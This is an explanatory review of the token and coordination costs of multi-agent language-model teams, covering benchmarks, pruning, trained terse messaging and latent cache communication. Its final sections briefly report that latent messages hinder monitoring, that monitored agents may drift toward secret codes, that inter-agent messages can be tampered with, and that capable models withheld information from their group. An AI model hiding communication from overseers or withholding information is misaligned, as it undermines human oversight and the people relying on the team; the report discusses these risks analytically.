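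They also describe the benefit of a summary over the original as

$$\Delta U = \Delta\tau - I_{\text{omit}} - \Lambda$$

where Δτ is the reduction in burden from not having to read the original, *I*_omit is the relevant information that the summary leaves out, and Λ is how much harder the summary's form is for this reader to use. The terms are defined so that the equation always holds, so it organises the possible causes of failure but doesn't predict them.

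The tests show large effects in both directions. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote messages of up to 128 tokens to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had to choose the next action and what to apply it to.

| Benchmark | No message | Full original | Short message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench, finding relevant code | 63% | 29% | 78% |
| ToolSandbox, using software tools | 89% | 90% | 65% |
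| τ-bench, customer service | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| BFCL, calling functions | 98% | 100% | 75% |

The harm from messages depends on which models write and read them, as well as on the task. When the smaller Qwen model wrote messages for a copy of itself, accuracy on ToolSandbox was 92%. When gpt-5.4 wrote them for gpt-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 80% without messages to 100%.

Xie and colleagues gave the same messages about code to eight reader models to separate the reader's errors from the sender's. Six of the models chose both the right file and the right action 69% to 73% of the time. GLM-5 did so 38% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 only 4%, although they found the right file 74% and 61% of the time. In a similar test, these two often proposed reading the file when the expected action was an edit. Reading a file before editing it can be sensible, and the scores cover single steps, so these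 figures may overstate how often the models would have failed at the whole task.

A stronger sender isn't always better either. Across 41 paired comparisons, it tended to help when the reader alone was right less than about 63% of the time, and to hurt when the reader did better than that. τ-bench was an exception, because the reader alone was right only 14% of the time, yet it did slightly worse with messages from the stronger sender than with messages from the weaker one.

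## Measured costs of coordination in teams of language models

Language models working in teams usually read far more tokens than they write, and the number of bits a task needs is a poor predictor of either amount.

### Reading and rereading

Suppose 20 agents each hold a sales figure below one million and all of them need the total. If one agent acts as a hub, the other 19 send it 20 bits each and get the total back in 25 bits each, so 855 bits are enough. Teams of language models rarely communicate this little, because they write in sentences and often discuss a task for several rounds. A model also keeps no state between calls, so the system resends each agent its whole conversation at every turn.

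Suppose the 20 agents discuss a task for five rounds, and each writes a 200-token message per round that everyone reads. After the first round, each agent has 4,000 tokens of messages in its conversation, including its own. After the second it reads those again along with 4,000 new ones, and so on. By the time it has read the fifth round and can answer, it has processed 4,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 60,000 tokens of messages. The whole team has processed 1.2 million. For *k* agents, *R* rounds and messages of *m* tokens, the total is

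$$k^2\,m\,\frac{R(R+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of agents quadruples this total, and doubling the number of rounds nearly does.

With a hub, 19 agents send their messages only to the twentieth, which writes one 200-token summary per round for all of them. The team writes the same number of tokens as before, but those 19 agents read only their own messages and the summaries. The table also counts 2,000 tokens of instructions that each agent rereads at every call.

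| 20 agents, five rounds | Hub | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that communicate | 19 | 190 |
| Message tokens written | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Message tokens read | 173,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Instruction tokens read | 238,000 | 240,000 |

With a hub, the other agents read much less, but the hub itself still reads 59,000 tokens of messages, nearly as many as each agent reads in the all-to-all discussion. Everything the other agents learn depends on the hub's summaries.

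A single agent also rereads its own conversation. Mane (2026) explains in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* that each step re-sends the agent's instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the latest tool output. Mane cites usage data from the company Vantage in which input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session, and a study in which an average coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as one turn of a chat about code.

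Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives much smaller ratios, probably because it compares agents with whole chats rather than single turns. Agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams of agents about 15 times as many. By these figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent.

### Having the data and still getting it wrong

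*SILO-BENCH* has 30 tasks based on the three communication patterns: aggregation, exchange with neighbours and the all-to-all shuffle. Each task's data is split evenly among 2 to 100 copies of a model, which decide for themselves what to send, using direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Testing every task with three models, six team sizes and three channels took 1,620 runs. On average, 36.9% of agents gave the right answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B.

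The table gives DeepSeek's results by pattern. Every agent had to give the complete answer, even for sorting, so the shuffle tasks also include sending the result to every agent.

| Pattern | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 85% | 69% | 38% | 41% |
| Exchange with neighbours | 62% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| All-to-all shuffle | 36% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

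Coordination explains only part of the decline. Each agent gets the same amount of data regardless of team size, so a team of 100 has 50 times as much to process as a team of two. When a single copy of GPT-OSS-120B held all the data, its success on aggregation tasks fell from 97% with two agents' worth of data to 20% with 100 agents' worth.

Teams still did worse than that single agent at every size and on every pattern. On shuffle tasks with ten agents' worth of data, the single agent succeeded 60% of the time and the team 9%. The size of the loss is uncertain because the figures for GPT-OSS teams in this comparison don't match those in the overall results. Pairs average 62% in one and 34% in the other. If the lower figure is right, the loss from coordination was even larger.

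The agents often found a sensible pattern by themselves. When 20 agents looked for the largest number, nearly all sent messages to one agent, as in the hub example. But in groups of 100, DeepSeek's agents sent only about 14 messages each, far too few for a shuffle, in which every agent needs something from every other agent. Leaders also emerged on the shuffle tasks, where they made results worse because they received more data than they could process.

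Many wrong answers came after the data had arrived. On aggregation tasks, 88% of DeepSeek's answers were close to the right one, but only 62% were exactly right. A near miss could also come from a missing number, so the message logs are better evidence. The designers classified about 300 runs, some of which failed in more than one way:

- In 112 runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough others. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 and answered 208 instead of 114.
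- In 90 runs, agents gave different answers. A team of 100 computing a checksum, a many-bit version of the parity task, produced 12 answers.
- In 86 runs, agents had received all the data and still computed the wrong result, such as 619 instead of 620.

Communication bounds cover at most the first of these failures. An agent with unlimited computing power would never fail in the third way. *SILO-BENCH* also counts only the tokens that agents write, which grew slightly faster than the number of agents. Leaving out the tokens they read understates how quickly total token use grows.

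### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team can outperform a single agent simply by using more tokens. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. On a public test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on its own. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

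In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave every system about the same token budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, to separate the effect of a team's structure from the effect of how many tokens it uses. They tested five structures with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without checking them. An orchestrator checks the outputs that agents return to it.

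| Structure | Turns per task | Extra turns | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator, with messages between agents | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The overhead of 58% to 515% is therefore measured in extra turns, not extra tokens. With a fixed token budget, more turns leave fewer tokens for reasoning in each. A single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, while a team with both an orchestrator and messages between agents had about 110.

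Over all benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Separate agents could research regulation, company filings and operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%, and every other team structure did at least 39% worse than one agent. A single agent could craft a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

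Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues put the amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by failed tasks. The success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other teams. Once the analysis accounted for other factors, the token-based measure had no significant effect on success by itself.

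They then fitted a formula to predict a system's success. It explained 37.3% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) among configurations held back from the fitting. A simpler formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so measures of overhead, messages and errors added almost nothing to the prediction.

The formula was better at choosing between structures. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability. But its predictions were less reliable for benchmarks left out of the fitting, so a designer with a new kind of task should expect less reliable predictions too.

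The result that held up best in Kim and colleagues' statistical checks was that using a team stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. They published a later version of the work as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a similar test with five team designs, four models and two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. On equal budgets, the single agent almost always did at least as well as any team. The researchers' explanation is that some information may be lost each time one agent passes work to another, while a single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning.

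### Speed and team size

Users may accept a higher cost if a team finishes sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this with Amdahl's law, an old rule about parallel computers. If agents can share a fraction *p* of the work and must do the rest in sequence, then *s* agents can finish at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast as one. Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast when *p* is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast when *p* is 0.2.

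Each team of one to five agents had 20 programming subtasks, with few, some or many dependencies between them. The median speedup over one agent was 1.36 when subtasks were assigned to agents in advance, and 0.88, a slowdown, when the agents had to divide the work themselves. Announcing a division of 20 subtasks among five agents takes only 60 bits, but the agents dividing their own work sent many messages, often blocked one another, and spent rounds talking without finishing anything. They also edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work, and started subtasks before their prerequisites existed. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

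With fixed assignments, the other agents wait for the slowest one. The median wait per round was 2.64 seconds with assigned work and 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up any unfinished work. The researchers made the assignments themselves, so the speedup of 1.36 doesn't include the time a leader would need to plan the work.

Token use usually grew faster than speed. On the tasks with the most dependencies, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

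Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured token use in teams of 1 to 32 agents that built eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at around eight agents, and then rose. This minimum doesn't make eight the best team size, because the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, and users pay for the total. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens on a task and eight agents together use 400,000, the tokens per agent halve but the bill quadruples. Wu and colleagues didn't report how the quality of the applications changed with team size, so we can't tell from their data whether the extra tokens improved the applications.

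### How much newer models change

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with several generations of Claude models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and could search anywhere. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

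The coordinating agents used about 100,000 tokens per flaw found, and the independent agents about 310,000. But roughly half of the 266 flaws the coordinating agents found were in parts of the code where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. Within the parts that both searched, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. The token counts also appear to cover only what the models wrote, not what 45 agents read on the forum. The stronger argument for using both methods is that they found only 12 flaws in common.

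These agents hardly depended on each other's work. To test agents on a task where they would, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents each spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, but the models differed in how they handled pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

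Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Random claims prevent this kind of collision in task allocation. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents that could coordinate only through a shared job queue sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The largest difference between models came in a test called a hidden profile, in which four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts that, once combined, should identify the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because they agreed on the option favoured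 by the facts they all knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Results from older models can go out of date quickly, because a better model can avoid mistakes such as wrong sums, early answers and overwritten files. The models in *SILO-BENCH* and in the tests by Kim and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier. One of the three models in the speed experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues was Sonnet 4.6, which left most of its pull requests unmerged in a large swarm.

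Better models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Better reasoning also doesn't remove the need to process earlier messages again, as long as agents communicate in text that the system resends at every call.

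### Whether a team is worth its price

The most useful price comparison, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), uses recent models. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, both alone and as teams in which a lead agent could hand work to up to five subagents at once. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Vals AI didn't limit teams to a single agent's budget. The score is the share of an application's tests that pass, and the costs are averages per application.

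| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min | 2.5 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min | 1.8 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min | 2.2 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min | 5.1 |

Only the first gain, of 7.3 points, was statistically significant. Most of the extra cost came from rereading cached text, which a model has already processed. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead agent read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Providers usually charge less for cached tokens, but the charges still add up at this volume.

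Sol's gain from a team at medium effort is an exception to the 45% rule, since the single agent already scored 77.6%. The two results are compatible because the team spent 2.5 times as much. Raising a single Sol agent's effort to the maximum added 11.4 points for $3.60, or about 32 cents a point, while the team added 7.3 points for $1.85, or about 25 cents a point, and was much faster. Opus alone at medium effort scored higher than any version of Sol and cost less than either Sol setup at maximum effort. In this test, switching to a stronger model was the cheapest way to pass 90%.

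The case for teams is strongest when agents can search separately and combine short results, as in financial research, compiling lists of board members and finding security flaws, and weakest when each step depends on the last or one agent already does well. Software falls in between, and the evidence there is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone, whereas none of the four comparisons by Vals AI found a significant loss. However, Vals AI ran each setup only once, and the uncertainty is wide. For Opus at maximum effort, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

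Most of these tests also assume that one agent could do the whole job. If the data is too long for one model, or its owners won't put it in one place, the alternative to a team may be to leave out some of the data. Splitting long texts helped the Llama models in the lookup test, where only one short answer had to be sent. But on the harder *SILO-BENCH* tasks of sorting or reorganising a hundred agents' worth of data, the single agent succeeded only 10% of the time, and the teams never did.

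## Ways to cut communication and choose a team's structure

The tokens that a team spends on communication depend on how many agents it has, how many links join them, how long the messages are and how many rounds they take. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, estimate the total as

$$C = K\,(c_S E_S + c_T E_T + c_q V)$$

where *K* is the number of rounds, *E_S* the number of links within a round, *E_T* the number of links that carry messages from one round to the next, and *V* the number of agents. The remaining factors are the tokens per message on each kind of link (*c_S* and *c_T*) and the tokens each agent reads for the question itself (*c_q*).

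Suppose five agents talk for two rounds, with 10 links within each round and 20 between rounds. If each message takes 200 tokens and the question takes 500, the total is 2 × (2,000 + 4,000 + 2,500) = 17,000 tokens. Removing half the links reduces the total by only 35%, to 11,000, because every agent still reads the question in both rounds.

### Removing links

Zhang and colleagues tested four GPT-3.5 agents on general-knowledge questions and found that randomly removing 10% to 30% of the links between them improved results by up to 2.83%. Their method, AgentPrune, tries to identify which links to remove. It needs more than three agents, a structure more complex than a chain, and a few questions whose answers it can score.

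AgentPrune gives each link a weight and samples versions of the team in which links with higher weights are more likely to appear. It runs these versions on the training questions and raises the weights of links that appeared in successful ones. A penalty on the rank of the table of weights favours simple patterns. After a few rounds, the method removes a set share of the links with the lowest weights, and the team uses the rest from then on. The training runs also use tokens, so the method saves tokens overall only if the team then answers many questions.

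Zhang and colleagues added AgentPrune to teams of five GPT-4 agents in two existing frameworks, AutoGen and GPTSwarm. They report that the agents read 28.1% to 72.8% fewer tokens, while accuracy changed by −0.93 to +2.79 points. The AutoGen teams' bills fell by only 17% to 19%, because the agents wrote about as much as before and written tokens cost three times as much as read ones. For one AutoGen test, the paper states a saving of 40%, but its printed token counts give 12%.

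*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with teams of LLM agents whose links other methods had already optimised, and in which most random removals made results worse. Its method removes one link at a time, reruns the team, and records whether the answer gets worse and whether repeated runs disagree more. After doing this for 40 training questions per benchmark, it trains a neural network to predict which links and agents a team can do without on a new question.

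With Qwen models of eight billion parameters, removing about a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents cut token use by 20% to 26%. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points, though it fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of team design and benchmark.

It isn't clear that learning which links to remove works better than just having fewer links. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that AgentPrune's teams did no better than teams with a moderate number of random links. Every agent in these tests sees the same question, so a message often repeats what its reader could work out alone. If agents hold different data, a link may be the only way for an agent to get a fact that the answer depends on.

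### Training agents to write less

Reinforcement-learning researchers trained agents to invent their own signals well before language models became common, and people often couldn't understand the results. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained Llama 3 models to send short messages that remain readable. In their question-answering tests, two agents each received part of the relevant documents. The agents hold many conversations about each training question, a formula scores the conversations, and the model learns from the best ones before the cycle starts again. The score is

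$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{tokens}_{\max}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{\text{loss}}$$

*R*_task measures the quality of the answer. The second term penalises length relative to the longest conversation about the same question. The last term rewards ordinary language, because the loss is higher when the untrained model assigns the text a low probability. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much length and readability matter.

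On one set of questions that require combining facts, untrained agents that debated scored 25.9 out of 100 and used 544 tokens. After training, they scored 74.2 with 55 tokens. Agents trained on a different question set scored 54.5 with 70 tokens, so more than half of the gain in score carried over, and the rest came from practice on the same kind of question.

The benefit was smaller when both agents saw the same problem. On a set of hard math problems, the trained pair solved 29.3%, while a majority vote of eight answers from one untrained model solved 35.7% but used about five times as many tokens.

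When Chen and colleagues removed the reward for readability, messages on the fact-combining questions shrank from 55 to 38 tokens, but the score fell from 74.2 to 66.7. The messages became too terse, and the agents tended to invent facts. Without the length penalty, the agents used four times as many tokens and scored 63.5. Most experiments used two agents and models with eight billion parameters, and training on mathematics transferred poorly to science questions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that AI companies would replace fixed roles and prompts with training of this kind.

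### Sending internal states instead of text

For every token it reads, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values from each layer in a KV cache, which it uses to generate later tokens. An agent that receives text has to compute these vectors from scratch, but it can use another agent's cache directly if both run the same model.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams that work this way without extra training. Each agent reasons by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input, usually for 40 to 80 steps. It then passes its cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text. On nine benchmarks, these teams wrote 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens than teams that exchanged text. They also finished about four times as fast, and their accuracy was 2.8% to 4.6% higher on average.

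This method reduces tokens and time but not bits. One internal state of the small model Qwen3-0.6B is 1,024 numbers, or about 16,000 bits at 16 bits per number, whereas a token of text carries at most 17 bits. The cache is even larger because it has vectors for every layer. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the cached positions, but even that is far more data than the text. Passing caches therefore makes much more sense within a data centre than over a slow connection.

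Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the receiving agent used the message. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, replaced each message with one about an unrelated question in five tests of two earlier methods, one of them Zou and colleagues' teams. Accuracy changed by at most 0.60 points, although the communication channel had raised it by as much as 15.44 points over the receiving model alone. For the other method, most of the gain came from the trained connection between the models, which helped the receiver whatever the message contained.

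Wu and colleagues trained a connection that depends on the content. The sending model drafts an answer, and the connection translates the keys and values from that draft into a form the receiver can read. On a general-knowledge test, a receiver with half a billion parameters scored 78.0% with messages from a sender with eight billion, 36.4% with messages about other questions, and 37.5% alone. But the sender alone scored 75.0%, so in this case using only the larger model would be almost as accurate, and the connection already requires that model to write a full draft.

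A better reason to communicate is that the models hold different evidence. When Wu and colleagues split the evidence for questions between the same two models, the receiver answered 42.5% correctly with their method and 34.6% when it got the draft as text. The sender alone got 35.2%. Their method beat text in all 14 such tests with different models, but in seven of them one model working alone beat both.

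*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models generally need a trained translator like this. An earlier translator was 956 megabytes and required both models to read the same text. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) reduced it to 13 megabytes and designed it for agents that have read different things. Their version was 8.5 times as fast as sending text. All of these methods need access to a model's internal states. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (August 2026) still described deployed teams as coordinating only in natural language.

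### Replacing the team with one agent

A single model can also play all the roles. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turns each agent's role into a skill, which is a short description and instructions for carrying it out. For example, instead of one agent planning a solution, another calculating and a third checking, one model does all three in order in a single call.

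Li tested this with GPT-4o-mini on three benchmarks, replacing three or four calls with one. This reduced tokens by 53.7% and waiting time by 49.5% on average, mainly because the model no longer had to process the same material again for each role. Accuracy changed by −2 to +4 points. On the coding benchmark, though, Li checked only whether the programs had valid syntax, not whether they worked.

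Under Li's conditions, a team can't be merged into a single agent this way if its agents hold private information, have opposing goals, run different models or must produce independent answers. A designer can sometimes remove the obstacle of private information by putting the data in one place.

Folding also fails when the model has too many skills to choose from. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar descriptions caused much of the drop. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points with ten pairs of similar skills. With 60 to 120 skills, having GPT-4o-mini choose a group first and then a skill within it raised accuracy from about 45% to about 84%. Li wrote the skills for the experiment and tested only these two older models,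 so newer models may handle larger libraries.

### A worked case: twenty agents with incident records

Suppose 20 agents each hold 50 of a company's incident records. Their manager wants to know the largest loss in any record, whether any two agents hold the same record, and the final list of incidents to publish. Each record takes 100 tokens, and each call to a model adds 2,000 tokens of instructions.

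Twenty agents need at least 19 messages to find the largest loss, because the answer depends on every agent's records. They can reach this minimum by making one agent the hub. Each of the others sends the hub its largest loss and the record's number in about 15 tokens, so the hub reads 285 tokens. If every agent wrote to every other, they would send 380 messages and read 5,700 tokens. The hub must count the reports before it answers, because a missing one could contain a larger loss. The agents in *SILO-BENCH* often answered too early.

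The structure has less effect on total token use. The agents read 100,000 tokens of records and 40,000 of instructions before they send anything, so the hub design uses about 142,000 tokens in total and the all-to-all design about 186,000. A single agent with all 1,000 records would read 102,000 tokens. If software can read the records, a short program can find the largest value without using any tokens.

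Checking whether two agents hold the same record takes more communication, because it amounts to set disjointness between each agent and the other 19. Each agent must therefore exchange bits at least in proportion to the number of records it holds, whatever the team's structure. Asking first doesn't help, since no agent knows which record to ask about.

But instead of sending whole records, each agent can use a program to reduce its 50 records to 40-bit fingerprints and send them to the hub in one message. There are 475,000 pairs of records held by different agents, so the chance of any accidental match is less than one in two million. If two fingerprints match, the hub asks both agents for the record, which adds at most four messages.

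A fingerprint takes about 10 tokens in hexadecimal, so a model acting as the hub would read 9,500 tokens. A program could compare the fingerprints instead. The hub can report a match as soon as it finds one, but it can't rule out a match until it has heard from everyone.

Fingerprints find only exact copies. If two agents describe the same incident in different words, a model has to compare meanings. Each agent could send a 25-token summary of each record, totaling 23,750 tokens, and the hub could ask for the full text of records whose summaries look alike. The hub would miss a match if the summaries left out the details that two records share.

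A published list is final, which rules out later additions, so it fails the monotonicity test and someone must decide when to close it. The simplest solution is to let only the hub do that. Nineteen agents submit their summaries, the hub waits for all of them or until a deadline, and a program merges the entries into a shared file. The list should name any agent that missed the deadline. The hub then sends each agent the file's location and fingerprint in a message of about 20 tokens. The whole exchange takes 38 messages.

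If any agent might lie, including the hub, the agents need Byzantine agreement. For 20 agents, six of them faulty, Dolev and Reischuk's lower bounds are only 16 messages with signatures and 35 without. Protocols in use send more messages. In Berman, Garay and Perry's protocol, a single exchange among all 20 agents takes 380. The agents would need to agree only on the list's fingerprint, and ordinary software could run the protocol. Agreement would ensure that everyone has the same list, but not that its entries are true.

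| Request | What limits the saving | Messages with a hub | Message tokens read with a hub | The same, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | Any agent may hold it | 19 | 285 | 5,700 |
| Record held twice | Bits grow with the number of records | 19 to 23 | 9,500 | 190,000 |
| Published list | Someone must close it | 38 | 24,130 | 475,000 |

The last column assumes that every agent sends its report to all the others and that models read all of them.

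### The price of sending less

If only one agent reads each record and sends only one message about it, no other agent can notice a mistake. If each agent's submission has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the published list will contain one 18% of the time. If a second agent reads each set of 50 records and the hub compares the two submissions, the hub can miss a mistake only when both agents make one. This happens for about 0.2% of lists if mistakes are independent. The second reading doubles the submissions from 19 to 38 and adds 140,000 tokens of reading. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so the benefit is probably smaller.

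Extra conversation is a less reliable safeguard because it spreads mistakes as well as corrections. Shen and colleagues tested this with six GPT-3.5 agents. When they made one agent give a wrong answer, its influence on the team's answer was up to 19% lower in a chain than in a fully connected team. When they gave one agent the right answer to a question the team had got wrong, its influence was 10.5% higher in the fully connected team. Their measure gives less weight to agents with more links, so it probably understates both effects. Teams with a moderate number of links between agents were the most accurate.

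Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Five GPT-4 agents arranged around a hub averaged 82.1% across six benchmarks, barely more than a single agent's 81.7%, while a fully connected team averaged 86.6% and a pruned version of it 89.7%. When the researchers gave agents misleading instructions, the pruned team scored 83.9% on general knowledge and the fully connected team 78.4%. A chain's score fell by up to 20.8%.

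A hub keeps the number of links low, but it doesn't necessarily stop errors from spreading. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread through teams with a hub almost as quickly as through densely connected ones, and more slowly through decentralised teams. Yet *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites experiments in which teams with a supervisor coped better with faulty agents than groups of equals did. The difference may depend on whether the central agent checks what it receives or only passes it on. In the incident case, the hub can easily check some things, such as whether each agent submitted 50 entries and whether those entries include the largest loss the agent reported.

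Short messages can also make a team harder to oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, notes that the reasons for a decision are scattered across the agents' logs even when every log is readable. Unreadable messages make this worse. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which proposes a method for sending internal states, acknowledges that they complicate debugging, monitoring and failure analysis. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts their agents' internal states into text. But Wu and colleagues' swap test shows that such a message may have little effect on the answer, so a readable translation wouldn't necessarily explain that answer.

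Tampering is a problem for both text and cache messages. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes attacks that alter messages between agents. People and filters can read altered text, but a changed cache looks like any other set of numbers. *KVMARK* therefore adds a watermark to the cache to reveal changes.

Readable text has limits too. The Australian framework notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does, and that monitoring messages can push agents towards secret codes if the rules conflict with their goals. A few readable messages can be easier to audit than a long discussion, since a person can check 19 short reports in a few minutes but not 380 messages.

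According to *Beyond tokens*, researchers have largely settled on using text for final answers and justifications and internal states for intermediate steps. For the incident team, keeping everything in text adds little overhead, because the messages are much shorter than the records the agents have to read anyway.
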